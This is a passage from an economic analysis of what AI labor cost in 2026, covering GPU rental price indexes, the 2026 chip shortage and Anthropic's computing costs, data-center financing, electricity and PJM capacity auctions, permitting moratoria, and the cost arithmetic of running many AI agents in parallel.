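Ornn's main index uses only completed deals, according to *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026). Silicon Data, a competitor, gathers tens of thousands of advertised prices from cloud providers, brokers and marketplaces, according to the reference guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about fixed-term contracts.

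SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the composite averages prices from many sellers, gives hyperscalers more weight and rejects implausible jumps. When a seller's price is missing, the composite reuses the last one for a limited time. These rules keep out bad data but can also make the index slow to reflect a shortage. The table shows SemiAnalysis' H100 prices per hour. The one-year figures are the midpoints of its published ranges.

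| Period | Composite | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.35 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.78 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | sold out | $2.08 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | not given | sold out | $2.40 |

Between October and March, the one-year rental price rose 38 percent while the composite fell slightly. On-demand prices didn't change before the chips ran out, so a firm trying to rent one in February couldn't get it at the advertised price. An index of advertised prices doesn't capture this kind of shortage.

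The disagreement was just as large in the autumn, as these prices per hour show.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud transactions | mid-October | $2.74 | | |
| Median advertised price | October 12–18 | $3.53 | | |
| Sarı's on-demand median | November 2 | $3.92 | | $9.32 |
| Silicon Data | late November | $3.10 | $6.94 | $7.59 |
| "Implied" price | November 28 | | $9.52 | $10.85 |

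The first two rows come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the fourth from Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, and the last from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Two measures of the B300's price, taken about a week apart, differ by 43 percent, so comparing one index with another can suggest a price change that never happened. Changes within a single index are more reliable, provided the index covers the same kind of contract throughout.

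### From October 2025 to October 2026

The one-year price of renting an H100 had dropped from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 by the autumn of 2025, and most people in the industry expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's much more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. But wider use of open models, and then of coding agents, absorbed the spare chips. Customers rented most of what remained in January and February 2026, and by March SemiAnalysis found it almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time.

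The H100's owners had bought their chips years earlier, so the increase to $2.35 mostly reflected scarcity rather than a higher cost of providing the chip. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. Others paid $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open by August or September.

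SemiAnalysis estimated that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so higher rents did little to discourage buyers. The large labs also worsened the shortage for everyone else by renewing contracts on older chips that would otherwise have returned to the market.

Rents for newer chips rose much more. The investor Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price rose 114 percent, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25 percent in July. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that B200 rents peaked in early November and had fallen 9 percent by late November, when they were still 48 percent higher than in late August. These figures imply that the peak was about 62 percent above the August level.

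The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, yet Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 for it in late November, about twice what Silicon Data reported for the H100. The two figures may come from different indexes, but a gap that large is hard to explain by method alone. It suggests that memory was scarce, which fits the evidence that agents need memory more than arithmetic speed.

### The first fall in rents

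In November, contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent in SemiAnalysis' data, the first monthly decline on record for most of those contracts. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports SemiAnalysis' explanation that new supply had arrived and demand had not weakened. For most of the year, nearly all new chips had gone into contracts of up to five years, leaving very few deals of under three years. That began to change when three sources of capacity appeared:

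- Nvidia was helping smaller cloud companies open more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs AI data centers, was building 3 gigawatts and planned to enter the short-term market.
- New American export rules left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to overseas customers, without tenants.

Much of this capacity wasn't running yet, but buyers could already reserve 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027, which improved their bargaining position in November. The third source had nothing to do with high rents, so suppliers' response to the shortage can't explain the whole decline.

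Parekh describes sharper cuts by SpaceX, which lowered its rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Ornn's B300 index fell 24 percent between mid-October and late November.

Musk replied that computing now had two markets, with rents falling for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections but still rising steeply for large, well-connected clusters. The distinction is plausible, because training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, and a buyer can't assemble such a cluster from scattered spare servers. But Musk was both a seller and a buyer, since SpaceX was looking for GB300s to run its Grok model so that it could keep more of its own chips for training.

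However, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered the cluster to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Size alone evidently didn't keep the rent high, but the H200 is an older chip, so this doesn't disprove Musk's claim about the newest clusters.

There were also signs of weaker demand. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). More supply and less urgent demand both lower rents, so price data alone can't show how much each contributed.

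### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic's accounts show what the shortage cost a large buyer. The table uses figures from the amended prospectus Anthropic filed in November for its share sale.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | about $4.3 billion |
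| Computing per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents | about 80 cents |

Each added dollar of revenue therefore came with about 80 cents of added computing cost, compared with an average of 48 cents per dollar of revenue the quarter before. A rising supply curve produces this pattern, in which the newest capacity costs more than the average.

The filing supports that explanation. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year ones. Anthropic normally reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). It would have had to order computing for the third quarter of 2026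 by about the third quarter of 2025, when its revenue was $1.4 billion. Revenue then grew twelvefold in a year, and Anthropic had to rent the capacity it hadn't reserved at short notice.

However, the 80 cents isn't the marginal cost of serving customers, because the bill includes training new models, which Anthropic could have increased even if sales had been flat. Customers may also have shifted toward products that need more computing per dollar. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them, revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion, and each added dollar would have come with about 72 cents of computing.

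The same figures allow a rough estimate of the short-notice premium. If prices and the ratio of computing to revenue had stayed at second-quarter levels, the third-quarter bill would have been about $8.4 billion, $1.5 billion less than it was. If short-term rents account for all of that difference, the $5.0 billion of computing would have cost about $3.5 billion under long contracts, a premium of roughly 40 percent. This assumes that training took the same share of computing in both quarters and that Anthropic bought no short-term capacity in the second. If it bought some, the true premium was higher. Ornn estimated in September that one-year contracts cost 44 percent more than five-year ones for H100s and 51 percent more for B300s, so the result is at least plausible.

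Anthropic plans to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity as dedicated data centers open. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That first year's payments are about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter computing bill. Once Anthropic has signed for this capacity, using more of it adds little to the bill, so its marginal cost should fall. But it risks paying for idle chips if its revenue stops growing.

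### The cost of borrowing

Builders pay for data centers years before they earn back the money, so the cost of a chip-hour depends partly on interest rates and lenders' willingness to take risks. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of IREN's data center for Microsoft at $43–45 million per megawatt, including chips. IREN borrowed for it at about 7 percent, because Microsoft is very likely to pay. IREN paid 9 percent on a loan to serve customers with weaker credit.

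The next table spreads $44 million over equal yearly payments and converts them to chip-hours. It leaves out power and staff, and assumes the equipment is worth nothing when the loan ends.

| Loan | Payment per megawatt-year | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, no interest | $8.8 million | $2.09 |
| 5 years at 7% | $10.7 million | $2.55 |
| 5 years at 9% | $11.3 million | $2.69 |
| 3 years at 9% | $17.4 million | $4.13 |

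Two extra percentage points of interest add only about 14 cents an hour to the rental price, while having to repay in three years instead of five adds $1.44. A lender who doubts that anyone will rent the chips after the first contract can therefore raise their price far more by demanding faster repayment than by charging a higher interest rate. This helps explain why three-year contracts cost more than $20 million per megawatt-year, but not why CoreWeave charged $40 million for contracts of a few months. At that price, an owner would recover the whole cost in little more than a year.

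Borrowing can also make the supply curve steeper, because the first data centers go to customers with excellent credit, such as Microsoft, while further expansion depends on startups and AI labs that may not survive a downturn. Some builders get around this by asking customers to pay in advance. Under IREN's recent contracts, customers pay 45 to 55 percent of the cost of the chips up front, compared with about a third in the Microsoft deal, so they bear part of the financing cost themselves.

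Suppliers have also started guaranteeing their customers' debts. Under a $63 billion arrangement, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom will absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. The guarantee should lower the interest rate, but a slump in AI demand could then leave Broadcom covering those losses while its chip sales fall.

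If lenders became more cautious, existing chips would keep running and might get cheaper to rent as weak customers dropped out. But new capacity would cost more, and the next shortage would take longer to end.

### How steep the curve was, and for how long

Ornn's data on the A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, include both price and quantity, which allows a rough estimate of the supply elasticity. Between March and September 2026, the on-demand price rose 20 percent and the number of A100s that providers listed rose 13 percent. That gives an elasticity of about 0.65, so a 10 percent increase in listed chips went with a 15 percent increase in price. Occupancy also rose, from 74 to 90 percent, so the number of chips rented grew 37 percent. Measured by chips rented, the elasticity was about 1.9.

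The lower number is the better guide when nearly all chips are in use, because providers then have few idle chips left to rent out. However, it is based on only one type of chip over six months. Some of the newly listed A100s probably came from customers whose long contracts had ended, which increases the on-demand supply but not the world's computing capacity. The short-run elasticity for the whole market could therefore be even lower.

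The severe phase of the shortage lasted less than a year. Rents began climbing quickly in January and had their first monthly fall in November. Traders seem to have expected rents to fall. In Ornn's September estimates, the monthly rent for a B300 was 94 percent of the one-month price on a six-month contract and 81 percent on a one-year contract. Together, these imply an average of 69 percent for the second six months of the one-year contract. Part of that drop may be a discount for commitment rather than a forecast. The ten months from January to November are close to the time it takes to order, install and connect chips when a building is ready, and much shorter than the two years or more a new memory plant takes.

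According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If demand grows faster than shipments, as it did in early 2026, rents could climb again.

The accepted task in the first section uses about 2 chip-hours, including failed attempts. At 2026 rents, it costs $33 at Microsoft's five-year rate of about $2.30 an hour and $47 at CoreWeave's short-term rate of $9.50. Although the higher rate is about four times the lower one, a firm that forecasts its needs well can save only about 30 percent on each task. The cost of work that needs a lot of computing and little human checking depends much more on when the firm reserved its chips.

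## Electricity, grid connections and building sites

A chip needs a building, cooling and a power supply before it can run. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of AI labor, so a higher electricity price raises that cost only slightly. A delay in connecting power costs far more, because a billion dollars' worth of chips may earn nothing until the power is available.

### Electricity's share of the cost

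SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. At an illustrative electricity price of $80 per megawatt-hour, each chip uses about 17 cents of electricity an hour, roughly 3 percent of a $5 hourly rent.

The accepted task in the first section uses about 2 chip-hours, so electricity accounts for about 33 cents of its $40 cost. If the price of power doubled and the chip's owner passed on the whole increase, the task's cost would rise by less than 1 percent. Power would have to reach $320 per megawatt-hour, four times the starting price, to raise a $5 hourly chip rent by 10 percent.

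Electricity matters more for chips that rent for less. It comes to about 7 percent of the $2.30 an hour that Microsoft pays IREN. An old chip that rents for 30 cents an hour and uses 17 cents of power would lose money if power prices doubled, and its owner would switch it off. But in 2026, even chips from 2020 were in demand.

### What a year's delay costs

At $5 a chip-hour, the 24,000 chips on a 50-megawatt site earn about $1.05 billion a year. The table compares this with the site's main costs, including payments on the five-year loan at 7 percent from the previous section.

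| One year at a 50-megawatt site | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chip rent | $1,051 million |
| Loan payments | $535 million |
| Electricity | $35 million |
| Left for staff, other costs and profit | $481 million |

An owner whose chips are already installed in a building without power loses the whole year's rent and saves only the cost of electricity. An owner that can postpone buying the chips and borrowing the money loses the $481 million, still 14 times the electricity bill. That second owner could pay about $1,100 more per megawatt-hour in the first year and do no worse than by waiting.

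The value of an early start depends on chips staying scarce. At $3 a chip-hour, only about $61 million would be left over, so the owner could justify paying at most about $140 extra per megawatt-hour.

### Power plants beside the data center

Many developers have begun building their own gas power plants on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026).

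At an illustrative price of $2,500 per kilowatt, a 50-megawatt plant of this kind would cost $125 million, or about 15 cents per chip-hour over five years at 7 percent interest. If running it costs about as much as buying power from the grid, the plant pays for itself by letting the site open a little over three months early. If the plant cost twice as much, the site would have to open just over six months early.

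On-site power has become scarce too, because so many builders can afford to pay for speed. SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines among the products whose prices AI demand pushed up sharply in early 2026. Turbine lead times now run to several years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure ran into many of the obstacles that private power plants face when they planned two gas plants for a large campus in New Mexico. The application for one plant listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase". To avoid stricter rules, the applicants kept each plant's projected emissions of nitrogen oxides just under 250 tons a year. State officials calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.

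In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But the fuel cells needed gas from a new pipeline, which New Mexico's land office refused to let cross state land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle could afford the equipment but lacked the permits it needed. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027.

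### The auction in the PJM region

The clearest figures on the supply of power come from PJM, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia. In its capacity auctions, PJM pays the owners of power stations to be available in a future year, and pays some customers to stand ready to cut their use. These payments are on top of the price of the electricity itself.

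The table uses prices from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the capacity PJM secured beyond expected peak demand. The last column shows what the price adds to the cost of running a GB300 around the clock.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve margin | Target | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% | 0.3 cents |
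| 2025 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% | 2.3 cents |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% | 2.9 cents |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 14.9% | 20.0% | 2.9 cents |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 14.7% | 20.0% | 2.8 cents |

In the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, the price reached the maximum that federal regulators allow, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. PJM can probably still avoid outages, but with thinner reserves and more risk. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 megawatts, down from 774 in the previous auction. Total offers rose by 3,447 megawatts, but mostly because PJM changed how much capacity it credits to each plant and because fewer owners held back from bidding.

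PJM also simulated the auction without a price cap. The price rose 71 percent, to $554.72, but the auction secured only 77 more megawatts, an increase of less than 0.1 percent. This implies a supply elasticity of about 0.001, so demand from another data center would raise the price but bring in almost no extra supply.

The simulation understates how supply would respond over a longer period. PJM reused offers that sellers had made knowing the cap was in place. It also held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which left little time to build a plant. PJM warns that the cap can discourage investment, so a high price that investors expected to last might bring in much more capacity by the early 2030s.

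PJM's price per megawatt-day has risen 11-fold since the year that began in June 2024, but this adds less than 3 cents to the cost of a chip-hour. The increase would matter much less to a data center owner than being unable to connect a site because PJM had no room.

### Queues and construction times

Requests to connect to the grid far exceed what anyone will build. By April 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts. Data centers made up more than 87 percent of the requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 gigawatts of the Texas queue as phantom demand. They put requests across the United States at more than 1,000 gigawatts.

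A place in the queue costs little compared with what it may be worth. Texas now requires developers to prove they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and agree to cut their electricity use when power is short. The fee is less than an hour's rent from the 50-megawatt site above, so a developer that intends to build once has good reason to apply in several places. Speculative applications slow the serious ones because engineers have to study how each proposed site would affect the grid.

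Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center. The difference suggests that permits, power arrangements and financing can take about as long as construction.

Even small projects run late. The developer DataOne planned to finish its first 50-megawatt building in New Jersey, for the cloud company Nebius, in four months. It took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took longer than putting up the shell. At Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, bad weather, permits and a redesign for new chips contributed to delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an explosion in a transformer, which converts high-voltage power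 for local use, also contributed.

The frequency of such delays is disputed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), using data from the research firm Sightline Climate, reported that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Sightline also found that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026 were under construction, which led to headlines claiming that half of that year's capacity faced delay or cancellation.

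Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They argue that Sightline mostly counts heavily publicized projects from inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent for the largest companies' own sites and by less than 5 percent for space that other developers lease out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and so has an interest in the dispute, but satellite images of building sites are better evidence than press releases.

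In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) count 33.8 gigawatts of capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states, with about three-quarters already under construction. They expect roughly 50 gigawatts worldwide, which would be enough for about 24 million GB300s. That is slightly more than the number of AI chips of all kinds that JPMorgan expected the industry to ship in 2027. Many of those chips use less power, although some of the new space will hold other equipment. A general shortage of buildings therefore looks unlikely in 2027, even if particular companies run short.

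The forecast for 2028 is much less certain. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, but builders haven't started work on most of it.

### Permits and local opposition

A moratorium is a temporary halt on new permits, usually for 6 to 12 months, while a government studies a type of development and writes rules for it. The number of local moratoria on data centers grew quickly in 2026, but trackers disagree on the total. In August, the National League of Cities published a non-exhaustive list of at least 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Three of the bans were permanent. By October, SemiAnalysis had counted more than 300 moratoria, while KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused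 data centers* (2026) counted bans as well as moratoria.

These totals give a Kansas farming county the same weight as a major data center market, so the amount of capacity the moratoria delay is more informative. SemiAnalysis' project-by-project audit, reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with local moratoria but expected delays to only about 2.3 gigawatts, at three projects. Most of the other projects were already protected or wouldn't need their missing permits until the moratorium had expired.

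Cancellations are also rising from a low base. Fortune (2026) reports 6 in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the research firm 10a Labs, uses a broader measure that includes delays. It counted 48 blocked or stalled projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reports that the tracker counted 75 worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

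Opposition doesn't always stop a project. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began a few weeks later.

State governments can delay far more capacity than towns can. Brookings reports that New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when it paused environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier, but the governor vetoed it. Oregon has frozen air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

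Texas matters most because Barkin and colleagues expect it to supply nearly 30 percent of the capacity added nationally in 2028, or more than 18 gigawatts, enough for about 9 million GB300s. In August, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited every data center seeking a grid connection (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Analysts at BloombergNEF thought the order put 20 percent of the national pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). In September, Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits, which also held up on-site power plants.

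Texas regulators were reviewing environmental permits again by mid-November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*), so that part of the freeze lasted about two months. It may return, because Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor, campaigned on a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. Republicans still control the state senate, so a new law would need support from both parties.

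Thomas finds that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Together they hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41 percent of the national total. Builders haven't started work on most of that capacity. Only 56.7 gigawatts are under construction nationwide, and the promised pauses mainly target projects that haven't broken ground.

### Water and land

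Data centers can cool their chips by evaporating water, or by circulating it in a closed loop and removing the heat with fans and chillers. A closed loop uses much less water but usually more electricity. A 10 percent increase in a site's power use would add less than 2 cents to the cost of a chip-hour, so a builder can easily afford to save water.

Data centers that save water can still face local opposition. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, an article by the cooling equipment company Iceotope, counts at least 42 local bans between early June and late July 2026 and warns that closed-loop cooling doesn't solve the problem. Seattle's council froze large projects after receiving more than 98,000 emails.

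Barkin and colleagues expect many projects to cope with demands for detailed water studies, depending on the cooling design and the local water supply. But Texas made a review of data centers' water use one of its conditions for reopening permits, so even a project that uses little water could have to wait for the state to finish the review.

Land is plentiful by comparison. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe an oversupply of early projects, many of them announced by landowners without financing, equipment or a completed grid study. Builders compete for the much smaller number of sites that have power and permits. At those sites, a generous offer to the community can cost little compared with the rent. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in benefits from one developer, about five days' rent at the 50-megawatt site above.

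### Who pays for the new demand

When data centers push up the price of capacity, other customers pay the higher price too. Capacity for a household that draws 3 kilowatts when demand peaks costs about $356 a year at PJM's current price, compared with $32 at the price for the year that began in June 2024. How much of the increase the household pays depends on its electricity supplier and its state. PJM estimated that the smaller price rise in its July 2025 auction would add 1.5 to 5 percent to some customers' bills, according to Energy Central.

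NRDC's *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load* says the latest auction will cost homes and businesses $16.4 billion. PJM replies in its report that this is not the total cost to customers, because some suppliers own power stations or have contracts at other prices. PJM is right about the coming year, but contracts expire, and power station owners will ask for more when they negotiate new ones.

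Data centers account for only part of the increase. PJM began crediting plants with less capacity for the year starting in June 2025, which reduced the supply it counts, and owners are closing coal plants. But PJM attributes most of the latest rise in expected demand to large new users. Fortune (2026) cites studies in which data center growth raises wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade.

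Some critics object more to who receives the money. New capacity will earn only about $62 million of the $16.4 billion, and nearly all the rest will go to existing plants. After an earlier auction, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association complained that customers were "overpaying the same legacy plants", Utility Dive reported. Removing the price cap would have cost another $13.3 billion for 77 megawatts of extra capacity. But high payments also give owners a reason to keep old plants open, and investors are unlikely to build new ones if they expect the government to cap prices whenever power is scarce.

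Several proposals would make data centers bear more of the cost:

- Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, wants them to pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy.
- Some developers already offer credits toward local households' electricity bills.
- PJM is preparing an extra auction to fill the shortfall, along with a "connect and manage" plan for data centers, Utility Dive reports. In general, such plans let large users connect sooner if they agree to cut their use when supply is short.

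Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against singling out data centers and would address rising demand through energy policy as a whole. That would treat a data center like any other large customer, such as a steel mill, but a steel mill is far more sensitive to the price of power. A data center that paid five times PJM's capped price would owe about 14 cents per chip-hour, so charging it for the strain it puts on the grid would barely change the cost of AI labor. But the charge could greatly affect whether a community agrees to host the data center.

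### A model of electricity demand to 2050

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, estimate how much power AI might use in the long run. They add AI computing to GCAM, an established model of energy, the economy and the climate, and run it for the United States to 2050. Electricity use in year t is

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

where S is the amount of computing and γ is the electricity needed per unit, including cooling and other overheads. S depends on two assumed elasticities. In the baseline, a 1 percent rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in its price reduces demand by 0.7 percent. The table shows the results when γ stays fixed.

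| Income elasticity | Price elasticity | Electricity used by AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.7 | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 |
| 2.5 | −0.2 or −1.2 | within 5% of the baseline |
| 3.5 | −0.7 | about 150% above the baseline by mid-century |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours, and 830 of them would be about 10 percent of American electricity use in 2050.

Kim and colleagues conclude that price-based policies would have little effect on AI's electricity use. Electricity's small share of the cost of a chip-hour supports this. If a tax doubled the price of power, a $5 chip-hour would cost about 3 percent more. With a price elasticity of −0.7, buyers would use only about 2 percent less computing.

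The income result is less certain because it depends almost entirely on the assumed elasticity. If incomes rise 50 percent, an elasticity of 2.5 multiplies demand by 2.8, while one of 3.5 multiplies it by 4.1. Kim and colleagues cite estimates of 1.6 to 2.0 for comparable services. Their baseline is already above that range, and nobody has measured the elasticity for AI labor over decades.

Even so, the baseline may be too low. Kim and colleagues include a scenario in which computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, close to the historical rate of efficiency gains they cite. Electricity use falls so low in this scenario that they call the result implausible and treat it only as a stress test. Because efficiency gains near the historical rate produce an implausible result, demand in the model probably grows too slowly.

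Construction plans point the same way. SemiAnalysis expects about 100 gigawatts of new American data centers in 2027 and 2028 combined. At an average of 60 percent of capacity, they would use about 530 TWh a year, more than the baseline figure for 2030. Some will open late and not all will run AI, but existing data centers would add to that total. The model also leaves out local grid limits, so it can't show how long a particular site would have to wait.

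### Price and speed

Rising electricity prices are a minor threat to cheap AI labor. If data center growth raised wholesale power costs by 29 percent, the top of the range Fortune cites, a chip-hour would cost about 5 cents more and the accepted task about 10 cents more. On-site power plants, better cooling and payments to neighbors cost more than that, but builders can afford them while chips rent for around $5 an hour.

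Delays can raise the cost of AI labor much more by keeping chips out of the market. Suppose they cut the number of chips available at any rent by 10 percent, while buyers want as much computing as before. With a supply elasticity of 0.65, the estimate for A100s in the previous section, a $6 rent would rise to about $7.06. This would add about $2.10 to the cost of the accepted task, more than six times the effect of doubling the price of electricity. The true increase would be smaller, because some buyers would drop out as rents rose.

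The type of rule a government imposes matters more than the cost of complying with it. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade or a different cooling system and keep building, but it can't pay to get around a freeze on permits. Because most of the capacity for 2027 is already under construction, a long freeze in Texas or several other large states would mainly raise rents from 2028 onward. Developers would have time to move some projects to other states or countries, though they might have to join a new queue for power there.

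## Coordinating many AI agents

A firm that has secured chips and power can run more agents at once, but what it gets for the money depends on how it uses them.

| Use of extra agents | Example | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | A thousand agents each answer a different customer | Cost per task stays the same unless chip rents change |
| Repeated attempts | Twenty agents each try to prove the same theorem | Each further attempt adds less to the chance of success |
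| One divided job | Ten agents write different parts of one program | Messages and repeated reading add tokens |

When tasks are separate, answering the thousandth customer costs about as much as answering the first. But two agents that edit the same file need to coordinate, even if nobody planned for it.

### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table compares two sets of problems on which a single attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time on average.

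| Attempts | Every problem has q = 0.1 | Half have q = 0.2, half are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 40 | 99% | 50% |

Even when attempts are independent, each extra percentage point in the chance that at least one succeeds costs more than the last. If an attempt costs $10 and has a 10% chance of success, an extra point costs $1 on the first attempt, $2.58 on the tenth and $7.40 on the twentieth.

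A buyer who can wait should make one attempt at a time and stop at the first success, which takes ten attempts on average when each attempt's chance of success, q, is 0.1. Launching twenty attempts at once uses about 23 attempts per solved problem, so the buyer pays more than twice as much to get an answer in the time of a single attempt.

Agents that run the same model share its gaps in knowledge, so when one fails at a problem, the others often fail too. Assigning them different methods can help.

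The buyer also has to recognize a correct answer. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being right, ten independent attempts produce at least one correct answer 65 percent of the time, but a buyer who picks among them at random is still right only 10 percent of the time. A reviewer who finds a correct answer 60 percent of the time when there is one raises that to 39 percent. Mathematics suits repeated attempts because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a person may have to read all ten versions of a market report.

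### Dividing one job

Amdahl's law gives the most that a team can speed up a job when part of the work can't be split:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the share of the work that one agent has to do alone, and n is the number of agents. In the table, s is 5 percent. The table also shows how many links a team needs in a hierarchy and how many it needs if every pair of agents communicates, which is n(n − 1)/2.

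| Agents | Speedup | Links between all pairs | Links in a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 499,500 | 999 |
| 10,000 | just under 20 | 49,995,000 | 9,999 |

If 5% of a task can't be split among agents, a hundred agents are about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than 20 times as fast. If the agents were people, the employer would pay the hundred about six times as much in wages as one person working alone, because most of them would spend most of their time waiting for the part that can't be split.

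Waiting costs much less with AI. An idle agent produces no tokens, so a buyer who pays by the token pays nothing for it. A long wait still adds some cost if the agent's cache expires. A firm that rents whole chips also pays for idle time unless it has other work for them.

Messages between agents use tokens, mainly when the recipients read them. If each of 100 agents sends a 500-token update to all the others, together they read 4.95 million tokens, which costs about $40 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million.

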